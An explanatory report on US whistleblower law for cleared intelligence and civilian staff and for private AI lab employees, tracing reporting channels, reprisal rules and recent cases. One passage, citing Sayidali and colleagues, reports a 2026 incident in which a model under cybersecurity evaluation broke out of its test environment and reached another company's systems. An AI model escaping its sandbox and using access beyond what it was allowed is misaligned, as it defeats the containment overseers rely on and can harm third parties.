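# Whistleblower protections for cleared government employees and for private AI lab staff

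## Who counts as a whistleblower, and what must a law protect?

A whistleblower is an insider who tells someone able to act, inside or outside the organisation, about wrongdoing or danger. Whistleblowers may be employees, former employees or contractors, and they may report to a manager, a regulator or a member of Congress. Employers sometimes respond with retaliation, which is any harm they inflict because of the report, such as dismissal, demotion, or the loss of a security clearance or company shares. Intelligence statutes call this reprisal. US whistleblower law is a patchwork of federal and state statutes that treat government staff differently from private staff, and government staff who handle secrets differently from other government staff.

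These differences matter for artificial intelligence because the people who build and test the most capable models often know things about them that nobody else does. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observed that AI labs, the private companies that develop these models, choose most of what the public learns about their practices. They found that outsiders had too little information about areas including testing before release. Federal agencies see a model before release only if its developer agrees. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary access and does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

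The law that applies to these insiders could also change if the government took over the labs. Ackerman (2026) supports a takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, while the R Street Institute (2026) opposes it in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no side, but sets out what a government-run project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area) would need to be safe. The technical teams working directly with the models in such a project would be the first to learn of many dangers, and Hastings-Woodhouse finds it unclear how far existing law would protect them if they spoke up.

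### Secrecy by law and secrecy by contract

Classified information is marked by the government for restricted handling because its release could damage national security. A security clearance is the government's finding that it can trust a person with such information. Cleared employees, the people who hold a clearance, may work for an agency or a private contractor. Disclosing classified information without authority can be a crime. Even without prosecution, losing a clearance can end a cleared employee's career, since most intelligence work requires one.

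The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief* (2018) defines whistleblowing as the lawful reporting of misconduct, such as fraud or waste, to people who can correct it. By that definition, an analyst who takes classified evidence of a crime to a newspaper is not a whistleblower. The analyst is one in the ordinary sense of the word, which is more useful for identifying whom the law leaves unprotected. Many whistleblowers in this sense never make a protected disclosure, the narrower category of reports that the law shields because of their content, their recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief.

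At a private lab the secrecy usually comes from a contract. A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, forbids an employee to reveal confidential information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company. A former engineer bound only by an NDA may tell a reporter that the company is careless, as long as he reveals nothing confidential, but a non-disparagement clause would forbid even that. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign such a clause, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

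Government agencies also use NDAs, but since 2012 federal law has required those agreements to include a statement of the employee's whistleblower rights, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024).

### Six questions for reading a whistleblower law

Whistleblower statutes differ so much that their titles give little guidance. Six questions make them comparable: whom the law covers, what those people may report, to whom they may report it, which kinds of retaliation the law forbids, who has to prove what, and what a whistleblower who wins receives.

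Many claims fail because the law does not cover the person making them. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects current employees, former employees and job applicants across most of the executive branch, but not in the intelligence agencies, for which Congress wrote separate provisions. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the U.S. House of Representatives' whistleblower office, also lists political appointees and people in posts with significant policy duties as excluded. Private workers depend on statutes written for particular sectors, and the technology industry has none of its own. Contractors are a recurring difficulty. Bommasani and colleagues point out that covering them may bring more accountability, but companies may also have to set up more reporting channels and legal arrangements.

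Whether a report is protected also depends on its content. The 1989 Act protects information that an employee "reasonably believes" shows a breach of a law or regulation, an abuse of authority, or gross mismanagement or waste. It also protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public's health or safety. The belief need not turn out to be correct. The list for intelligence employees is similar but explicitly excludes differences of opinion over policy, strategy, analysis or spending priorities, unless the employee has a reasonable concern that something is illegal or unconstitutional.

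Whether a disclosure is protected can depend as much on who receives it as on what it contains. Some statutes protect only reports to Congress or to an inspector general, an official inside an agency who investigates waste, abuse and illegality and reports to both Congress and the agency head, while others protect public statements. Under the 1989 Act, the permitted recipients depend on the kind of information, so an employee may be free to publish one document but have to take another through official channels. Intelligence employees' whistleblower protections do not cover leaks of classified material to the media, however serious the wrongdoing.

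Nearly every statute bars retaliatory dismissal, but protection against other forms of retaliation is more limited. Some laws cover a suspension only if it lasts long enough, and the House guide notes that a whistleblower can challenge the suspension of a clearance only after at least one year. Most laws do not cover an investigation that an employer opens to discredit the whistleblower, unless it leads to dismissal or another listed action. They also generally do not stop an employer from referring the whistleblower for criminal investigation on a false pretext, or from suing a private employee for defamation.

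Proof often decides the cases that remain. Under the 1989 Act, as the National Law Review sets it out, the employee must first show four things by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that each is more likely true than not:

1. The employee made a protected disclosure.
2. The employer afterwards took, threatened or withheld a personnel action, such as a dismissal or a promotion.
3. The officials responsible knew of the disclosure.
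4. The disclosure was a contributing factor in what they did.

The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same if the employee had kept quiet, which is a much higher standard. Shifting the burden matters because employers seldom write down a retaliatory motive. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case to show how little an outsider can establish about the reason for a dismissal, and how remaining employees may interpret it.

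Remedies, the last of the six, commonly include reinstatement, back pay and legal fees. Much depends on how an employee can seek them. Some statutes offer only an administrative hearing, while others give a private right of action, which lets the person harmed sue in court, sometimes before a jury, without waiting for an agency to act. Deadlines for seeking relief range from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives an employee who suffers reprisal no way to seek relief.

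### Safety for the reporter and effect on the danger

A law may protect whistleblowers generously on all six points and still not reduce the danger they report. An engineer could file a report, keep their job, and never learn that the recipient ignored it. In other cases, a disclosure ends a dangerous programme but also the career of the person who made it. A channel's safety for the reporter is therefore separate from its effect on the danger, and potential whistleblowers seem to weigh both.

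*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation at fault, and between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation. (The ranges reflect cases where the record was incomplete.) Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report each appeared as a deterrent in 40 to 80 per cent of cases. Better protection against dismissal would ease the fear of retaliation but do little about the doubt that anyone would act. The sample is small and leans towards famous cases. It also includes only people who eventually got a report through, so it cannot show how many others had the same worries and stayed silent.

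In discussing the dissent channels that some federal agencies keep for staff who disagree with a decision, Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes reporting channels from resolution channels. A reporting channel makes leaders aware of a dissenting view but places little obligation on them to respond, whereas a resolution channel obliges the organisation to work through the disagreement. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, a panel of three people, ideally with relevant expertise and from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews a technical objection, and the objector can appeal. A resolution channel should therefore do more to address a danger than a reporting channel. But the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that investigates retaliation against federal employees, has described whether whistleblower statutes cover the use of dissent channels as "untested", so staff may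 be unsure whether the law protects them even when a channel is good at getting problems examined.

### Illegal conduct and lawful but dangerous conduct

Most whistleblower laws were developed to deal with lawbreaking such as fraud, and they suit AI poorly. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a lab that releases a model without following its own published safety policy has clearly taken a risk but may have broken no law. In June 2024, 13 current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They similarly complained that ordinary protections covered reports of illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal.

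Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They consider it unclear whether any current law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned a government body. The 1989 Act protects warnings of a substantial and specific danger only when they come from government employees. A federal bill still pending in November 2026 would extend protection to AI company staff who report a failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

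There is a reasonable case for tying protection to illegality, because the employee, the employer and the court can all check the conduct against a statute. Under a danger standard, they would have to judge a forecast, and the law might protect someone who has merely lost an argument about acceptable risk and takes trade secrets or hazardous details outside the organization. The intelligence rules exclude policy disagreements for a similar reason. But a legislature has to foresee a hazard before it can forbid it, and in a field as new as AI, insiders will often see the hazard first.

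Even a danger standard may not fit AI well. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a "substantial and specific" danger could be hard to show, because nobody can say with much confidence when or how a powerful model will cause harm, and experts disagree widely about the odds. One proposed fix would protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Sayidali and colleagues are more comfortable with the existing wording. They note that federal law has used it for decades and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak. Both points can be true, because a court may accept a danger well short of catastrophe and still want more specificity than an early test result can supply.

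### One engineer in four positions

In a hypothetical case, an engineer works on a test of whether an AI model would help somebody make a biological weapon. The model fails because it gives more help than the test's limit allows. Some days later, the engineer reads the report sent to the people who will decide whether to deploy the model and finds that the failed result is missing. The engineer has seen the original data and has good reason to think the omission is dangerous, but has not yet told anyone.

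In version A the omission breaks a law, because a binding rule required the report to include the result. Congress is considering a duty of roughly this kind for private developers. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would make them give the National Security Agency information about their safety tests before release, and the resulting reviews would examine whether a model could assist with biological weapons, as MeriTalk reports. In version B the omission breaks no law. The test was voluntary, nobody had a legal duty to pass the result on, and the engineer can point only to the danger. (In real life a general statute, such as the one against false statements to federal agencies, might reach some omissions of this sort; version B assumes that none does.)

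The engineer knows the same thing in each case, but the employer, the source of the secrecy, and what the engineer stands to lose all vary.

| Position | Employer | What keeps the result secret | What is at stake for the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency employee | One of the 18 agencies and offices of the US intelligence community, such as the National Security Agency | Classification | Job, clearance, possible prosecution |
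| Cleared employee of a civilian department | A department outside the intelligence community, such as Commerce | Classification | Job, clearance, possible prosecution |
| Cleared employee of a contractor | A private company working on a government AI programme | Classification and the company's NDA | Job, clearance, possible prosecution, a civil suit |
| Uncleared employee of a California AI lab | The lab itself | An NDA, perhaps with a non-disparagement clause | Job, equity, a civil suit |

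In each position, the engineer has to find a recipient who may lawfully see the missing result and has the power to keep the model out of use.

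## To whom may a cleared intelligence employee report danger?

A cleared intelligence employee may legally report danger to several people, most of them in the executive branch. President Obama's 2012 directive on whistleblowers with access to classified information lists supervisors in the employee's direct chain of command, the agency head, and the agency's inspector general. It also lists the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the 18 intelligence agencies, and the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, whose office is part of the Director's. A 2014 statute added the House and Senate intelligence committees and their members, according to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a Congressional Research Service history.

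These lists matter mainly for protection against reprisal. They do not require a supervisor to act or an agency head to tell Congress. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 does impose that kind of duty. It sets out a procedure for sending complaints to the intelligence committees without exposing classified information. Congress adopted the procedure because it thought the lack of one might have kept the committees from learning what they needed for oversight.

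In 2010 Congress created the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community and gave it nearly the same procedure as the one from 1998, so many employees can now choose between inspectors general. PolicyRisk's *§416 Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, an online copy of the 1998 procedure as it stood in September 2026, lists the options. Staff of the National Security Agency (NSA) and three other defence intelligence agencies may go to the Defense Department's inspector general, and FBI staff to the Justice Department's. Employees of any intelligence agency may go to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. The CIA has its own inspector general and a parallel statute. The procedure also covers people assigned to an intelligence agency, its contractors' staff and, since December 2024, former employees reporting something from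 their time in the job.

A cleared engineer at the Commerce Department would usually fall outside it. Anyone may send the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community an ordinary complaint about an activity under the Director's authority, including one about a substantial and specific danger to public health and safety. But an ordinary complaint has no deadline for reaching Congress.

### From complaint to committee

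The procedure applies to an "urgent concern", a statutory category of serious intelligence matter. The deadlines below come from the 1998 provisions and from the later statute, which PolicyRisk's *§3033 Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* reproduces as of April 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Start of the period |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector general at one of the four defence agencies passes the complaint to the Defense Department's inspector general | 7 days | Receipt of the complaint |
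| The inspector general decides whether the complaint appears credible and notifies the agency head | 14 days | The employee confirms an intention to report to Congress |
| The agency head forwards the complaint to the intelligence committees, with any comments | 7 days | Receipt from the inspector general |
| The inspector general tells the employee about each action taken | 3 days | The action |
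| The agency head tells an employee who wants to approach the committees directly how to do so securely | No limit | No limit |

A credible complaint should reach Congress within 21 days of the employee's confirmation, or 28 if it starts with an inspector general at one of the defence agencies. Until December 2024, the 14-day period began when the inspector general received the complaint. It now begins only when the employee confirms an intention to tell Congress, so an employee would be wise to state that intention in the complaint itself. *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*, on the website of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), still gave the old rule in April 2026.

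The complaint must be in writing, but the inspector general has to help the employee write it or, if that is not feasible, write down a spoken complaint. Another amendment of December 2024 covers employees who come across something they were not cleared to see. If they take it to the inspector general under the applicable security rules, the law treats the disclosure as authorised, and it does not breach a non-disclosure agreement or the laws on unauthorised disclosure. The amendment does not excuse taking the material home, but it could matter in a secret AI programme, where an engineer might find the failed result in a compartment they had no formal access to.

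If the inspector general finds the complaint not credible or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may contact either or both intelligence committees directly. The employee must first give the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact Congress, and then obtain and follow the agency head's directions on how to do it securely. The agency head has no deadline for giving those directions, and no court can review how the agency head or the inspector general handles any of these steps.

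In the meantime, the employee may tell any member or staffer of the committees that a complaint exists and when the inspector general received it, but may not reveal its allegations. The committees can then at least ask why they have not received the complaint.

The procedure works least well when the complaint is about the person who has to forward it. Under the 1998 provisions, the agency head decides whether he or she has a personal conflict of interest and, if so, returns the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it to the Director of National Intelligence and, for a defence agency, also to the Secretary of Defense. The 2010 statute provides no alternative route, so the Director receives even those complaints that are about him or her.

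The inspector general may not reveal the employee's identity without consent unless the investigation makes it unavoidable or a Justice Department official is deciding whether to prosecute. DeVine points out that this duty binds only the inspector general, so it does not stop journalists or members of Congress from publishing the name if they learn it.

### What counts as an urgent concern

The definition of an urgent concern covers three things. The first is a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or executive order, or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. The second is making a false statement to Congress about a material fact concerning such an activity, or wilfully withholding such a fact from Congress. The third is a reprisal against someone for reporting an urgent concern.

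Congress rewrote the first branch of the definition of an urgent concern in December 2022. The problem no longer has to involve classified information, and a complaint to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community no longer has to concern something under the Director's authority. The problem must be a matter of national security and "not a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters". In March 2022, Congress had already given the inspector general sole authority within the executive branch to determine whether a complaint is an urgent concern.

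An employee who looks up the 1998 provisions will find both changes only in the notes, with a pointer to a savings provision, because Congress worked from the wording of October 2021 when it reorganised the Inspector General Act at the end of 2022. The main text, as PolicyRisk prints it, still refers to activities "involving classified information" and omits the sentence on sole authority. DeVine treats the definition as substantively the same in all the statutes, which is plainly what Congress intended. Still, an NSA employee who wants to rely on the newer wording has a clearer text to cite if the complaint goes to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community instead of the Defense Department's.

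### Would a warning about a lawful but dangerous model qualify?

In version A of the engineer's case, leaving out the failed result broke a binding rule, so the complaint fits the words "violation of law" and the exclusion for policy differences hardly applies.

Version B, where the omission was lawful, is less certain but still promising. The first branch covers a serious "problem" or "deficiency" as well as a violation of law, so the engineer does not need to show illegality. The engineer's complaint is that the people deciding whether to deploy the model have an incomplete account of what it can do. This does not ask anyone to overrule a policy, and those people might all agree with the engineer once they saw the result.

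The answer changes if the decision-makers have read the failed result and want to deploy the model anyway, perhaps because they think the intelligence gain is worth the risk. Even if the engineer is right that this is a terrible mistake, an inspector general could fairly call it a difference of opinion on public policy, since the disagreement is about how much danger the government should accept. A dispute over whether the test was good enough to detect the danger falls in between. That question is technical, and this exclusion mentions only public policy, which makes it narrower than the corresponding exclusion in the reprisal rules. But test standards often contain a judgement about acceptable risk, and nobody outside the executive branch can correct an inspector general who reads the exclusion broadly.

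The model must also relate closely enough to an "intelligence activity". A model that NSA analysts use on intercepted messages should meet that requirement. The answer is less clear for an NSA review of a private company's model before its commercial release, which looks more like safety regulation than intelligence. If Congress gives the agency that role, as the bill introduced in November 2026 proposes, reviewers could be unsure whether this procedure covers what they find.

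The branch on false statements and withholding from Congress may work better in some cases because it does not exclude policy differences. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a proposal to require the Director to tell the committees about novel uses of AI before the intelligence agencies deploy them. If that became law and an official deliberately left a material test failure out of such a notice, the engineer could complain about the withholding without having to prove that the deployment was unwise.

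If a complaint does not meet the definition, the inspector general can still investigate it as an ordinary complaint, and must immediately report particularly serious or flagrant problems to the Director, who then has seven days to tell the committees. However, the inspector general decides whether to invoke this reporting duty, and the employee cannot compel the inspector general to do so.

### The 2019 Ukraine complaint

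On 12 August 2019 Michael Atkinson, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, received a complaint about a telephone call between President Trump and the president of Ukraine. He found the complaint credible and urgent. The 14-day period after receipt ended on 26 August, and the acting Director, Joseph Maguire, had until 2 September at the latest to forward the complaint.

He did not send the complaint. The White House Counsel's Office told him that executive privilege, the president's claimed power to keep some communications confidential, covered much of it. His own office also asked the Justice Department whether he had to send it. *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the IG of the Intelligence Community*, the department's opinion of 3 September, concluded that he did not. The department reasoned that the complaint fell outside the definition of an urgent concern because the president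 was not a member of the intelligence community and his conversation with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity. The opinion dealt with the 2010 statute but added that the result would be the same under the 1998 Act.

The formal channel failed at the step that depended on the Director, but Congress still learned of the complaint because a separate provision requires the inspector general to notify the committees of an unresolved dispute with the Director. Atkinson used that provision to tell them that a complaint existed and that he could not send it. The committees obtained the complaint itself later in September, after the dispute had become public, and it led to the president's first impeachment.

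The 2022 amendments solve part of the 2019 problem by giving the inspector general exclusive authority within the executive branch to determine whether a complaint is an urgent concern. The Justice Department can no longer override that finding. But the amendments do not address executive privilege, which presidents regard as a constitutional power. They also still rely on the Director to forward complaints, and no court can order the Director to do so under these provisions.

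### The 2025 complaint about Director Gabbard

When another Director next faced a complaint, it took far longer to reach Congress. An intelligence employee filed it on 21 May 2025. It alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and that an agency's legal office had failed, also for political purposes, to refer a potential crime to the Justice Department.

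The report concerned a call between two foreign nationals, intercepted by the NSA, in which they discussed a person close to President Trump. In CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*, the whistleblower's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, relayed his client's claim that Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, took a paper copy to the White House chief of staff and directed the NSA to send the details only to her instead of issuing the usual wider report. An intelligence official told CBS that analysts could not tell whether the callers were gossiping or spreading deliberate misinformation. Gabbard denied wrongdoing.

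Two inspectors general considered the complaint. Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, first concluded that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not determine whether they were credible. On 9 June 2025, after receiving new evidence, she found that the allegation about restricted distribution did not appear credible, but she still could not assess the one about the potential crime. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence and reporting of a potential crime* (Bertrand, 2026) drew this account from a letter to Congress by Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox. Johnson's office closed the matter administratively in June 2025.

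Fox, a former aide to Gabbard, took over in October. He wrote that he would probably find that a similar complaint was not an urgent concern. One of his grounds was that the office had taken no further investigative steps after closing the file, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*. This ground is weak because the definition of an urgent concern depends on how serious the alleged problem is. An office's decision to stop investigating is poor evidence of that, especially when the office had never managed to assess one of the allegations.

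Johnson's finding should have let the whistleblower go directly to the committees, which the whistleblower chose to do. This still required security directions from Gabbard's office, and the inspector general's office asked for them at least monthly from June. In October ODNI's general counsel told Fox that the "complexity in the classification" of the complaint had contributed to the delay. Gabbard told him in December that she had not known about the problem and would provide guidance as soon as practicable. She gave final approval on 30 January 2026. Fox hand-delivered the complaint to Congress on 2 February, 257 days after it was filed and the same day *The Wall Street Journal* revealed its existence.

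Fox also blamed the 43-day government shutdown that began in October and the wait for Senate confirmations at ODNI. The classification problem may have been real, since he called the underlying intelligence the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent-concern complaint. The shutdown explains much less of the delay, because the whistleblower had already waited nearly four months when it started.

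Even then the complaint went only to the Gang of Eight, the Democratic and Republican leaders of the two chambers and of the two intelligence committees, who had to read it and hand it back. Bakaj said that he still had no guidance on sharing it with the other committee members, and that officials had also raised executive privilege. When he offered to brief lawmakers or their staff himself, ODNI's general counsel advised against it in a letter, warning that he or his client might break the law by disclosing classified information, even inadvertently (quoted in AP's *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress*, 2026). The warning had some basis in law, since a whistleblower who skips the security directions loses the protection of the procedure and may face prosecution, but the same office had not supplied those directions.

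Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said that both inspectors general had found the complaint not credible and that the coverage was an attempt to smear Gabbard and the administration. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, stressed that Johnson had initially treated the matter as urgent, but said he could not judge the complaint's credibility because the copy he saw was so heavily redacted. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was concerned about both the complaint's contents and the delay.

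Crawford and Warner each left out part of Johnson's findings. Crawford's summary fits the allegation about distribution but not the one about the unreported crime, which Johnson could not assess. Warner was right that Johnson had called the complaint urgent, but she did so only on the assumption that it was true. The delay is open to criticism whoever is right about the merits, because the law provides a direct route to Congress for complaints that an inspector general has not found credible.

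A future inspector general could cause more trouble by ruling that a complaint is not an urgent concern. AP takes Fox's remark to mean that the complaint would never have gone to lawmakers under him. DeVine, writing before this case, reads the 1998 Act more broadly and concludes that Congress wanted to hear allegations of wrongdoing whether or not officials thought them urgent, provided that the employee protected the secrets. The current text is unclear about which view is right, and a court is unlikely to settle the question because of the ban on judicial review. This uncertainty would affect the engineer in version B most, because an inspector general who saw the warning as a policy disagreement might claim that the direct route was closed.

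The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill reported in May 2026, would address the missing deadline by letting an employee approach Congress if the Director gave no security directions within seven days of receiving the employee's statement. The committee's later report instead describes the clause as requiring inspectors general to provide the guidance within seven days. The bill's wording would help a whistleblower more, because an official could not block the approach to Congress by staying silent. But the bill would change only the 2010 statute and the CIA's, so an NSA employee who had gone to the Defense Department's inspector general would still have to wait. It also does not set out how an employee could discuss a top-secret complaint without committing an offence.

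Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the committee, voted against the bill. In Gorge News Center's *Wyden Votes ‘No’ on Flawed 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2026), he objected that it dropped bipartisan whistleblower protections that the committee had included for years. He also opposed ending Senate confirmation for the general counsels of the CIA and ODNI. Under the bill, the Director would appoint ODNI's general counsel. In the Gabbard case, the general counsel's office explained the delay and warned the whistleblower's lawyer.

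### How independent is the inspector general?

The procedure lets one official, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, decide what is urgent and what is credible, so its value depends heavily on that official's independence. The president appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent and, by law, without regard to political affiliation. The inspector general can see all relevant records, and high classification alone does not justify refusing access. But the inspector general works under the Director's general supervision and cannot subpoena an intelligence agency. The Director may also stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, as long as the committees receive an explanation within seven days.

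Only the president can remove the inspector general. In April 2020, Trump dismissed Atkinson, the inspector general who had handled the Ukraine complaint, and put him on leave for the notice period. Congress tightened the rules in 2022, and the president must now give the intelligence committees detailed, case-specific reasons 30 days before a removal takes effect. Similar limits apply to placing an inspector general on leave. The committees can object during the 30 days but cannot veto the removal.

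In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without the required 30 days' notice. They included Robert Storch of the Defense Department, whose office receives urgent concerns from the NSA and the other defence intelligence agencies. Storch and seven others sued. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the eight, reasoning that the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

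## What protects a cleared employee from retaliation?

Federal employees do not lose ordinary whistleblower protection just because they hold a security clearance. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 excludes people based on their agency or post. The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 2302*, leaves out the FBI and six named intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the NSA. The president may exclude any other agency or unit whose main function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but only before the personnel action in dispute. The Act does not require employees to work in an unclassified environment, though DeVine describes it as covering employees who do. The statute even sets out how employees may lawfully disclose classified information. The Act therefore normally protects an engineer with a top-secret clearance at the Commerce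 Department, but not one doing the same work at the NSA.

### What the 1989 Act allows with classified material

The Act protects disclosures of wrongdoing or danger differently depending on who receives them and whether the information is classified.

| Recipient | Unclassified information | Classified information |
|---|---|---|
| The Special Counsel, an inspector general, or an official chosen by the agency head to receive disclosures | Protected | Protected |
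| Congress | Protected | Protected if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources and methods |
| Anyone else, including the press | Protected unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure | Not protected |

The engineer at the Commerce Department could take the failed test result to a congressional committee if that department classified it, but an inspector general would be the safer choice if the NSA did. The Act also provides that nothing in this part of it authorises a personnel action against an employee who discloses information to Congress. A lawyer could argue from this that the limits on classified material matter less than they seem to, but an engineer would be unwise to risk a career on that argument.

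The Act protects more policy disagreements than the urgent-concern procedure does. It covers even a complaint about a lawful, discretionary policy decision if the employee reasonably believes the complaint is evidence of wrongdoing or a danger on the Act's list. If Commerce officials read the failed result and approved the model anyway, the engineer would still have a case, as long as a "disinterested observer" who knew the essential facts could reasonably see a substantial and specific danger.

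The Supreme Court considered the rule on public disclosures in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, on a terrorist threat to long-distance flights, involving weapons hidden in cameras and children's toys, as Liptak (2015) reported in *The New York Times*. Shortly afterwards the agency decided to take marshals off some of those flights to save money, and MacLean told a journalist at MSNBC. After the story appeared, several members of Congress criticised the decision and the TSA reversed it within 24 hours, according to JD Supra's *Dep’t of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean*. The agency later dismissed MacLean for revealing "sensitive security information", which its regulations protected but which was not classified.

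The government argued that the TSA's regulation made this a disclosure "specifically prohibited by law". The Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It held that a regulation does not count as "law" for this purpose, and that the statute under which the TSA wrote the regulation did not itself prohibit the disclosure, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the statute did prohibit it, according to Oyez, an online archive of the Court's cases. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the ruling might leave the confidentiality of security information to the "idiosyncratic judgment" of individual employees, but said that Congress could amend the law or the president could forbid such disclosures by executive order.

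*MacLean* helps cleared staff only with unclassified material. If Commerce withheld the test result only under a departmental rule, the engineer could give it to a newspaper and keep the Act's protection, unless a statute specifically prohibited the disclosure, as a trade secrets statute might if the result came from a private lab. Once an official has properly classified the result under the president's executive order, the Act no longer protects giving it to a newspaper. Securing protection can also take years, as the Court ruled more than eleven years after MacLean spoke to the journalist.

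### Who enforces the 1989 Act?

Two agencies enforce the Act. The Office of Special Counsel investigates complaints of retaliation and can ask the employer to correct it. If the employer refuses, the Special Counsel can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member body that hears federal employees' appeals and can order reinstatement. An employee can also go to the Board without the Special Counsel once the Special Counsel closes the complaint or 120 days pass without a result. A federal appeals court can then review the Board's decision. The Office of Special Counsel also files briefs in important cases, including one supporting MacLean, according to its *Supreme Court Decision in DHS v. MacLean Upholds Whistleblower Protections* (2015).

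Both agencies lost independence in 2025. In February President Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, who gave up his legal challenge in March after an appeals court allowed the removal to take effect. Trump also dismissed Cathy Harris, a Democratic member of the Board, and for about six months the Board had too few members to decide appeals. Its administrative judges kept hearing cases, but an agency that lost before a judge could delay the final result by asking the full Board for review. The Board could decide appeals again in October, when the Senate confirmed a second member. In December a federal appeals court upheld Harris's dismissal. A Board member who rules against the administration may now fear dismissal, which makes the Act less dependable than its text suggests.

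### The rules for intelligence employees

Until 2012 intelligence employees had only weak and uneven protection against reprisal. Aftergood (2012) explained in *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* that President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19 in October of that year because Congress had not extended the 1989 Act to these employees. Angela Canterbury of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, welcomed the directive at the time. In *President Obama Issues Landmark Directive for National Security and Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, she credited the president with taking up protections that Congress had dropped.

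The White House directive *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012) has two main prohibitions. The first bars officials from using dismissal, demotion or other personnel actions to retaliate against intelligence employees for a protected disclosure. The second bars them from retaliating through decisions about a person's access to classified information. It applies across the executive branch, so it covers an engineer at Commerce as well as one at the NSA.

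Congress put both prohibitions into statute in 2014 and has amended them since. The intelligence statute on personnel actions, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 3234*, is in some respects broader than the 1989 Act. It protects reports of mismanagement, where the 1989 Act requires gross mismanagement. It also protects disclosures that employees make in the normal course of their duties. The 1989 Act protects such disclosures by people whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing only if they also show that the employer acted in reprisal. An agency might try to place a full-time safety tester in that group, but the intelligence statute has no such extra requirement. Unlike the directive, however, the statute does not expressly list an order to undergo psychiatric testing as a personnel action.

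The rule on clearances, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 3341*, has a narrower list of recipients. It protects reports to Congress that follow the urgent-concern procedure but, unlike the personnel rule, does not separately name the intelligence committees and their members. An NSA employee who speaks directly to a committee member can therefore cite a plain prohibition against dismissal. To defend the clearance, the employee would have to rely on a more general sentence, under which nothing in the list authorises action against someone who lawfully discloses information to Congress.

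Enforcement is a larger weakness. The personnel rule leaves it to the president, who must follow the methods of the 1989 Act "to the fullest extent possible". Intelligence employees cannot take their claims to the Office of Special Counsel or the Board. Under the directive, the agency's own inspector general reviews the claim and may recommend reinstatement, back pay or damages. The agency head must "carefully consider" the recommendation. The directive also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

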